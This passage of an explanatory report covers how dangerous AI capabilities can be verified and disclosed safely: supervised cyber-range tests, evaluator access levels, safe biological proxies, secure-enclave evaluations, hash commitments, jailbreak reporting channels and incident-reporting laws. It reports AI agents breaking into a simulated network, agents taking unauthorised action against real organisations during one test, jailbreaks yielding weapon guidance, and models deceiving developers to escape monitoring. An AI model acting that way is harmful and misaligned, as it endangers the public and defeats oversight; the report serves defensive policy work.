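Finally, the scheme depends on a single host, IBBIS, which could close, lose its staff or come under government pressure. The agreement with Microsoft provides for a trusted successor if IBBIS can't continue, and the endowment makes a sudden closure less likely. Neither helps if somebody breaks into the archive. Keeping a second copy elsewhere would protect against loss but give thieves another target. For a sealed annex about an AI model, the host could instead store the encrypted file and leave the key with a different organisation. A thief would then have to rob both organisations, and a government would have to pressure both. Legitimate readers would also have to wait for both, so this arrangement is better suited to archived material than to details needed in an emergency.

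## Showing that a capability is real without giving away the method

Restricting who can read a report protects its details, but officials and companies that receive only the summary still have to decide whether to believe it. Acting on a mistaken warning is expensive, yet Anthropic says the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 came with only verbal evidence. The best proof is usually the transcript or the working exploit, but each additional reader could leak it.

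There are several ways to support a warning without sharing the proof. An outside examiner can run the test and report only the result. Researchers can test a harmless stand-in. A sealed computer can run a test on a model while keeping both secret. A finder can also publish a cryptographic hash of a report, which fixes the report's wording without revealing it. All of these methods still require the recipient to take something on trust.

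### A trusted examiner runs the test

In a supervised demonstration, an examiner whom both sides trust runs the test on a secured machine and tells everyone else only what happened.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result of this kind on December 1, 2026. It had built Zero Energy, the simulated computer network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI had deliberately left a way in to its earlier simulations, but it left none in this one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

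AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Defenders can infer from these costs that an attacker would not need a large computing budget.

A reader can also estimate the model's true success rate on this network from its 12 successes in 12 attempts. If the true rate is *s*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *s*^12. This is below 5% when *s* is less than about 78%, so the true rate is probably higher than that.

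AISI disclosed much more about the network than about the attacks. Its technical report describes how the network was divided, what defences it had, where the models started and what they had to achieve. Zorz summarises the attacks in far more general terms, writing that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, drawing on fields such as cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. A security expert can learn from this summary that the models did original research, but not how to repeat it.

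The company was fictional, so details of the test could not help anyone rob it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security evaluator Irregular describes tests it ran partly on real software and hardware, where a full account of a success could give readers a working attack. Irregular reports success rates instead. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real systems, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. Two examiners with different tests found a large improvement between the same two models, which is better evidence than either result alone.

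The warning also included advice that organisations can start acting on without knowing how the models got in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, told them to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The result leaves much unproved about attacks on real companies. AISI tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies for the public. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and was not watched by a security team. AISI had turned off one protective feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But more time or better tools might have let the models do more, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network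 on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

A set-up error by AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. AISI disclosed this and plans to test the two starting positions separately. The disclosure makes the institute easier to trust, but it also shows a weakness of supervised demonstrations. Outsiders who see only the results could not have discovered the error, so they depend on the examiner's competence as well as its honesty.

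Bare results are also easy to misread. Some news coverage compared the model's fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months people had spent on the network. Thesis9 points out that people spent those five months building the network, so readers can't learn anything about human attackers from the comparison.

The secured machine has to contain the model as well as keep outsiders out. An examiner who demonstrates a dangerous ability on a machine with an open internet connection may cause the very harm the warning was about. In July 2026 AISI gave models a hacking challenge with access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The Zero Energy tests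 ran with no internet access.

### How much the examiner may see

Confidence in an examiner's result depends on what the developer let the examiner do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine the first two into three levels.

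| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Put questions to the model and read its answers | The minimum, such as a yes-or-no statement about the developer's own results | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal workings and train it further on chosen data | Substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests | A significant jump in ability |
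| AL3, white-box | See all the internal workings and choose how to retrain the model | Comprehensive information, including full test reports and transcripts | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

An evaluator with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, so they may miss an ability that a better question would reveal. With deeper access, they can train the model further, which can bring out hidden abilities, or interfere with its internal workings, which has revealed some abilities that questioning alone had not. Deeper access also reduces false alarms, because an evaluator who knows how the developer ran its own tests can better interpret an odd result.

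These limits matter much less for a warning than for a reassurance. One clear success proves that a model can do something, however little access the examiner had. On the scale used by Charnock and colleagues, testing a model with its safety filters off still counts as black-box access, which is enough to show that a model can break into a network. A failure proves much less, since the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, as AISI notes of GPT-5.6 Sol. A recipient should therefore ask more about access when an evaluator reports that a model is safe.

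Time affects confidence in the same way. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. AISI was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November because it had spent months preparing the test.

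A developer can raise confidence without disclosing much. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing a thief could use. But METR had to take OpenAI's word for it, and a developer with something to hide could make the same statement.

More access also gives the examiner more to leak. Full transcripts may name particular pathogens, and somebody who has studied a safety filter closely knows how to get past it. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that the evaluation doesn't depend on, giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, and setting accounts to expire automatically. Developers have accepted some of this risk. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic let American and British government researchers examine their models,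 and that they found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Testing a harmless stand-in

An examiner can't always run the dangerous test, even in private. The Paraphrase Project's researchers rewrote toxins to test DNA-screening software but never made the rewritten versions. To find out whether those versions still worked, they would have had to produce new poisons.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Microsoft and elsewhere, used harmless proteins as proxies for hazardous ones. They rewrote the harmless proteins with the same kind of AI tools that could be used on hazardous ones, then tested in a laboratory whether the rewritten versions still functioned.

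The tools produced proteins that, according to computer predictions, had much the same shape as the originals, but a similar shape did not guarantee that a protein still worked. Ikonomova and colleagues conclude that the tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it still worked and avoided detection by the screening software. They also found that testing the rewritten proteins took a lot of time, skill and money.

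The laboratory results suggest that many of the rewritten toxins would not have worked, and show that computer predictions can overstate the danger. An attacker with a list of promising designs would still have to find out which of them worked.

The reassurance is limited, though, because a method that does not work reliably may still work sometimes, and a patient attacker might need only one success. Toxins may also survive rewriting better or worse than the stand-ins did, and design tools have had more than a year to improve since the study. Ikonomova and colleagues offer their test proteins as a benchmark, so other laboratories can repeat the work with newer tools.

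The main advantage of a safe proxy is that the researchers can publish their method and let anyone check it, because the material is harmless. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the results also hold for the dangerous proteins, and the public can't check that. A government laboratory with the legal authority to handle a few of those proteins could compare them with the proxies and publish only how closely the two agreed.

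A developer could choose a proxy that makes the danger look small. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the proxy instead of the developer and announcing before the test what would count as success.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

An outside group may have questions about weapons that it doesn't want a developer to see, because the questions may be hazardous and because a model that has seen them in training will score misleadingly. The developer, in turn, doesn't want to hand over its model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

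A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can both send their balances to a program in an enclave, which names the richer one, deletes the numbers and shuts down. A test of an AI model works in a similar way:

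1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud company's computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software inside the enclave and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to use. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the signed message, so nobody can pass off an old message as a new one.
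3. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
4. Both parties approve the code. If one of them has hidden part of its code, a program checks that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, gives the results to the people both sides have chosen, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, a rehearsal that used nothing secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computing.

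The first test with real secrets came in 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models. Some of the questions, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyber attacks, came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. Staff at AVERI, one of the evaluators, decrypted and judged the answers to the reserve questions.

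Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the pilot. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary and would have taken too much work to rewrite. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google's own services also signed and verified the message about what was running in the enclave.

An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't cooperate against the user. In this pilot the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google, which was also the cloud company. In September researchers published an attack called DDRop, which affects enclaves on Intel and AMD chips, including the Intel technology that the pilot used. The attacker needs control of the server and a device attached to its memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A stranger would struggle to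 get either, but the company that runs the data centre already controls the server. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions, but an evaluator with very hazardous questions should choose a cloud company that has no stake in the result.

An enclave would also let a company test its jailbreaks on a competitor's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. But someone would probably still have to read the model's answers, and a dangerous answer is still hazardous after it leaves the enclave. The parties could release only a score, but then they would have to trust the program that computed it.

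The method is also too slow for an emergency unless the parties prepare in advance. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews now cause more delay than the computing does, so a standard contract would help as much as a faster chip. The largest models would need many linked chips, a setup nobody has yet tried for this kind of test. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

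### When the government holds the secrets

An AI company's staff can't tell whether their model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct, because the government holds the hazardous knowledge needed to check it. Officials can tell, but if they confirm it, they may give away a secret.

Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's specialists tested Claude and gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They could do this without teaching Anthropic how to build a weapon. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two groups. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun using the classifier, which had been 96% accurate in early tests, on conversations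 with Claude.

The government kept its most dangerous knowledge secret, Anthropic got a usable tool, and the public got one accuracy figure. Anthropic can't tell which signs the agency left out of its list because they were too sensitive to share. Outsiders can't judge whether the test conversations resembled those of a real weapons programme. The list is also mildly hazardous, because it shows what worries the experts.

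This approach works when the recipient of a warning knows more about the danger than the finder does, as a nuclear agency nearly always will. It would be harder to copy in biology, where universities and private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and no single agency could supply the whole list.

### Fixing a report's content and date

A finder may want to keep a report secret for now but be able to prove later what it contained on a certain day, for example if a developer quietly fixes the problem and then denies that it ever existed. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible.

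A hash function turns any text or file into a short string of fixed length. A widely used one, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same result, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a finder who has published one can't later substitute a different report.

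Suppose the invented evaluator whose volunteers used a chatbot in a laboratory exercise wants to commit to a single sentence naming the chatbot and the stage at which it helped. The evaluator publishes the hash of the sentence in March. In June, when the new filter works, it publishes the sentence, and anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches the one published in March.

Hashing the sentence by itself would be a mistake. If there are 20 popular chatbots and 15 plausible stages, a reader can write out all 300 possible sentences, hash them in less than a second and see which one matches. The evaluator should therefore put a random string *r* in front of the report *m* and publish

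*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that one text follows the other. If *r* consists of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 16^32 possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to get through them all, and it would have to do that for each of the 300 sentences. The evaluator keeps *r* secret until June and then publishes it with the sentence.

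A 50-page report is much harder to guess than one sentence, but it needs a random string too. A reader who has the redacted version may have only a few gaps to fill, and could test guesses against the hash until one matched.

The evaluator can also hash each part of the report separately, with a different random string for each. It can then reveal the claim and the scores while keeping the transcripts sealed. If it later gives a vetted reader the transcripts and their random string, the reader can confirm that nobody has altered the transcripts since March.

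A hash proves only that somebody had a certain text by the time the hash appeared, and only if the finder published the hash somewhere they can't backdate, such as a newspaper. It doesn't prove that the text is true, since someone can hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one. Nor does it prove who wrote the text, since a thief could hash a stolen report.

A dishonest finder could also publish 20 hashes, each of a report accusing a different chatbot, and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. A registry that recorded every hash under its owner's name would expose the trick, because people could ask about the other 19. A finder who loses the random string can no longer prove that the report matches the hash, so the string needs a safe backup.

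A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. FDD's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) considers using such proofs to detect weaknesses that several critical infrastructure operators share. When a ransomware attack shut down an American fuel pipeline for six days in 2021, nobody could see which other pipeline operators had the same vulnerability.

However, the statement has to be one that a computer can check, such as whether a certain input crashes a certain program. A finder could therefore in principle prove that an exploit works while keeping it secret. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools must become more efficient before people can rely on them for large computations. No program can yet determine whether a set of laboratory instructions would produce a dangerous virus, so for a biological warning someone with the right expertise still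 has to read the sealed annex.

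## Who should receive the report

A sealed annex is useful only if it reaches somebody who can check the claim or reduce the danger. Software researchers use a process called coordinated disclosure to warn such people, and most proposals for AI adapt it.

### How researchers report software flaws

A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, and the two agree on a deadline. The company fixes the flaw and users install the fix. The researcher then publishes the finding, usually within a few months of reporting it.

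The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers hear of it, and it stops the company from burying the report by ignoring it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the deadline as a compromise that researchers and companies reached after a long struggle.

If a flaw affects several companies, the researcher can report it to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has accepted reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory when the repairs are ready. If they are not ready after 45 days, it usually publishes anyway.

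Much of this works for a hosted AI model, because the developer can change the model while the finder waits. The comparison is weaker in three ways.

Models from several developers may have the same weakness even if they share no code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Suppose one technique works on five chatbots. Four developers block it within two weeks, and the fifth needs ten weeks. If the first developer to finish announces its fix, attackers learn that the technique is worth trying on the fifth chatbot. The embargo therefore has to last until the slowest developer finishes or the deadline passes.

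A fix may also only lower the risk. A software patch usually closes the hole it was written for, but a chatbot filter lets some attempts through. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer notices and suspends the account. The finder and the developer should therefore agree in advance how good the filter has to be before the embargo ends. Even then, publishing a description of the weakness would be safer than publishing the exact prompt.

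Developers cannot fix some dangers, such as those from a model whose weights are public. In these cases, the most useful recipients are people who can build a defence outside the model, and the publication date has to depend on their progress.

### A government clearinghouse

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a clearinghouse within the US government. This central office would receive reports, rank them and send them to people who can act. Joe O'Brien and colleagues wrote the paper in 2024 after interviewing 66 experts.

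The office would collect reports of dangerous abilities, including ones that a model shows without a jailbreak. The reports could concern chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, large-scale manipulation, or a model's ability to act without human control. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report such abilities, while independent researchers and employees could do so voluntarily.

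Clearinghouse staff would identify the kind of danger a report described and pass the report to a working group under a lead agency. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would handle cyber attacks, and the agency that manages the nuclear stockpile might handle nuclear weapons. Reports of a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council. If no agency was responsible for a danger, such as a model that copies itself to other computers, the clearinghouse would coordinate the response until it found an agency to take over.

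The proposal would rank reports by the response they need. CISA already sorts software flaws this way, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". Two officials who disagree about whether a danger scores seven or eight out of ten may still agree that somebody should act this week. They would also need to agree on rough numbers for words like "high", because one might use it for ten expected deaths and the other for a thousand.

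In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, academics test a new version of a biological design tool and find that it has become much better at designing viruses. The developer reports this, or the academics do if the developer fails to. A military laboratory checks the designs, health agencies prepare countermeasures, and DNA companies improve their screening.

In the example, that response involves at least seven government departments, agencies and scientific bodies. If five people at each read the hazardous details, and each had the 0.5% chance of leaking assumed in the earlier examples, the chance of at least one leak would be about 16%. The proposal also suggests sending reports to a whole working group at once, perhaps by mailing list. Sending the claim that way would be convenient, but including the annex would be reckless. O'Brien and colleagues advise the clearinghouse to collect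 only what it needs to rank a report, and the same rule should apply to what it sends out.

Congress has not created the office. The proposal's fallback was to keep using the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### One report for many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, instead proposes a standard report for flaws in AI systems and a coordination centre to pass it to everyone affected. Its definition of a flaw is much broader than O'Brien's category of dangerous capabilities and includes ordinary safety failures.

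Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built part of this. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), they surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found them hard to use together. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and they found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

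FLARE-AI is a free online form that begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The reporter can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the form can also send reports directly to CERT/CC.

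The system doesn't store reports centrally, so a thief can't steal them all from one place. But a finder who sends a hazardous transcript to a dozen recipients creates a dozen copies, some of them in ordinary email accounts. The finder should send these recipients only the claim and wait for a suitable one to ask for the evidence. The form already stops submissions of child sexual abuse material, which is often illegal even to possess, and tells the finder which authorities to contact. A finder with a weapon recipe needs similar directions.

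There is little evidence so far on whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had already found. The tests revealed confusing terms and missing options but couldn't show how developers would respond.

### Where to send a jailbreak

A person who finds a universal jailbreak has few places to report it. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting one. Both paid for jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but only if they had accepted the researcher into their programme. Members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer graded their findings by criteria they couldn't see.

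Anthropic's agreement bars members from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent. It is unclear whether a member may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Joining the programme could therefore prevent the kind of warning that coordinated disclosure is meant to provide.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they had. Google said that these problems need long-term work by several disciplines, and relied on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI offered an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated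 reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because of pressure that followed the government's June order, not because cyber jailbreaks are a different sort of risk.

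The timing fits their explanation, but there is also a good reason to treat the two subjects differently, since no patch makes a biological method harmless. That justifies lasting secrecy about the chatbot's answers, but not stopping a researcher from saying that a jailbreak existed or from privately warning another developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed agreement would make roughly this distinction. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let them notify governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would:

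- accept reports all year from people whose identity it has checked
- grade them by a common standard
- tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time
- publish figures on how long each developer takes to fix its models

The clearinghouse would depend on developers to pay the bounties, so it might hesitate to publish figures that embarrass them. A fixed levy that no company could withdraw would reduce this conflict of interest. The two authors also have an interest, because they find jailbreaks and researchers like them would gain credit and payment. Their account of the existing channels could still be accurate, and they give enough detail for others to check much of it.

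### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum already passes some warnings between companies. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership, according to its *Progress Update*.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. They can use it, for example, to improve safeguards, test models or prepare for incidents, but not to make a competing product more capable. In principle, this answers one of the main objections to telling a rival about a dangerous ability, but the limit is difficult to enforce because the recipient's engineers can't forget what they have read.

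In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed six participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A warning shared only among them would not reach SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers of open-weight models. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures for how many warnings members have exchanged or how quickly they acted on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish information on how much members use the channel.

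Another industry group is working on incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, is developing a framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. These records could help investigators but could also contain a complete account of a successful attack, so the exchange will need rules about who can open them.

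### What the official recipients accept

By December 2026, California (under SB 53) and the European Union had official recipients for reports about advanced AI, and New York was about to have one under the RAISE Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
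| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code of practice |
| Required fields | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement, whether it involved internal use | The same four | Under the code, details such as the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response |
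| Public-records requests | Incident reports exempt | Incident reports exempt | Confidentiality duty, with exceptions to the right of access |
| Hazardous attachments | Secure portal, but no required field for an annex | No provision in the reporting section | Secure channels for full reports on new models |

The reporting triggers matter most to someone with a hazardous finding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

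All three require actual harm. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. New York's law includes the same provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

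A transcript in which a chatbot plans a biological attack that nobody has carried out would therefore not be a critical safety incident, and neither would the tests in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. Coordinated disclosure is meant to deliver warnings like these before anyone is hurt, but the incident rules in both states mostly don't cover them.

Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary might include a dangerous ability, but because it covers only internal use, it need not mention what members of the public could do with the model.

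The EU's trigger also depends on harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than the state laws. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a full report on a new model's most serious risks by the time they release it, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The AI Office can then learn of a dangerous ability in these developers' models before anyone has misused it. An outside researcher could take a finding to the EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office to a risk.

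### Is a short and plain statement enough?

California's form requires "a short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the same phrase. This is a good rule for a first alert. A developer can write that a user injured four people by following its model's advice, that it has suspended the account, and that it is changing its filter. Officials would learn from this that they need to act, but someone who stole the report would not learn anything they could copy.

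It also makes short deadlines realistic. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline which assumes a full investigation will produce unreliable reports. The point is sound, though the Forum's members have an interest in lighter duties. New York lets developers send an amended report when they learn more, so the first report can be brief.

Nobody can tell from a short statement whether the claim is true or whether other developers' models would give the same advice. Somebody has to see the evidence to check, and Section 1422 sets out no procedure for requesting or receiving it. The section requires New York's office to let only authorised staff see reports on internal use, but it doesn't require this for incident reports, which are just as likely to have a hazardous annex.

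If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority may be a police force. A police station is a sensible place to report a planned attack, but it is unlikely to have secure storage for a weapon recipe. Here too, the developer should begin with the claim and whatever information officers need to protect people.

Outsiders have a weaker position than developers. In both states, members of the public may report a critical safety incident, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for doing so. But New York's office must review reports from developers and only "may" review reports from the public, so no official there has to read an independent evaluator's warning, even if it is correct and urgent.

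### Keeping reports out of public-records requests

Both state laws address freedom-of-information requests, which were one of the obstacles to sharing the bird flu details in 2012. According to CalMatters' summary, SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from California's Public Records Act. New York's law does the same, and the exemption still applies under state law when its office sends a report to another government body.

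The exemptions have gaps. New York's covers reports made under the section, so a voluntary warning about an ability that has not yet hurt anyone may be protected only by the general exceptions in public-records law. A state also can't decide how federal law treats a copy it sends to the federal government. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep developers' information confidential, and EU law on access to documents has exceptions for public security and commercial interests. These protections are probably adequate for a weapon recipe, but a finder should ask which one applies before sending it.

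The public will still get some information about reports that are exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), and New York will report similar information from 2028.

### Receiving a dangerous document safely

A recipient with good legal protection can still lose a document to a thief. The safest first message contains no hazardous details at all. An evaluator might write:

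> We have evidence that a widely used chatbot gives serious help with one stage of making a biological weapon. We know of no one who has been harmed. We have not published anything and will not do so before 1 June. Please name a person qualified to read the evidence and a secure way to send it.

Recipients need the sentence about publication to decide how fast to act. Longpre and colleagues found that only two of the 12 systems they surveyed, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked for this information.

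The recipient can then supply a public encryption key, which anyone can use to lock a file that only the holder of the matching private key can open. The finder should check the public key by telephone or another separate route, since an impostor could supply a false one. Email encryption usually leaves the sender's address and the subject line readable, so the subject line should not mention the model or the weapon.

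Encryption protects the file only until someone opens it. The recipient should open the annex on a computer with no internet connection and store it apart from the main report. The ordinary case file can hold the claim, a reference number and the name of the person responsible. Most staff will need only that, and somebody who breaks into the office's email won't find the annex. An office that uses a commercial chatbot to summarise its post should also avoid giving it annexes, because that would send the details to another company.

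The people who open the annex must be able to judge its contents. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that existing government hotlines aren't normally staffed by AI experts. An official who can't tell whether a transcript is dangerous will either set it aside, which could lose a real warning, or forward it to colleagues for advice, which shows the hazardous details to more people. A small office can't employ a specialist in every weapon, but it can arrange in advance which virologist or nuclear agency to call.

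Some reports will come from AI agents. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026), published in September, describes two new hotlines that let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Post Today's *แนวทางใหม่รับมือ AI Agent หลุด สู่แนวทางให้ Agent ขายกันเอง* (2026) notes that one of them, the AI Contact Hotline, has raised questions about whether agents should police one another. An agent may attach everything it has observed, including passwords or a working exploit, without recognising that any of it is hazardous. Such a hotline needs an independent security audit before it accepts real reports, and it should reject attachments until a person asks for them.

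### When too many reports arrive

Even a secure office with good staff can fall behind. O'Brien and colleagues expected their clearinghouse to receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year and to need 15 staff and about $8 million annually. At the upper end, the office would get about four reports every working day.

Project Glasswing shows how badly that kind of estimate could fail. In this programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model to find flaws in their software. When Anthropic announced the programme in April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws and that the great majority were still unpatched.

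The flaws Glasswing found were in ordinary software, and its maintainers had had little time to repair them. Reports that a model can help build a weapon should be much rarer. But Glasswing shows that AI can find flaws faster than people repair them. Researchers can also use AI agents to search for jailbreaks, so reports about models could multiply in the same way.

Even a small shortfall in an office's capacity to assess reports can soon cause long delays. An office that can assess 20 reports a week but receives 25 will have a backlog of 260 after a year. If it assesses them in the order they arrive, a new report will wait 13 weeks, so whether the developer had 72 hours or 15 days to send it will make little difference.

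The office therefore has to rank reports before studying them properly. FLARE-AI's opening questions would help, as would grouping reports of the same underlying weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted reporters an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front. That would save time, but an unknown student with an important finding could wait indefinitely behind well-known organisations. Staff could prevent this by reading a few randomly chosen unsigned reports every week.

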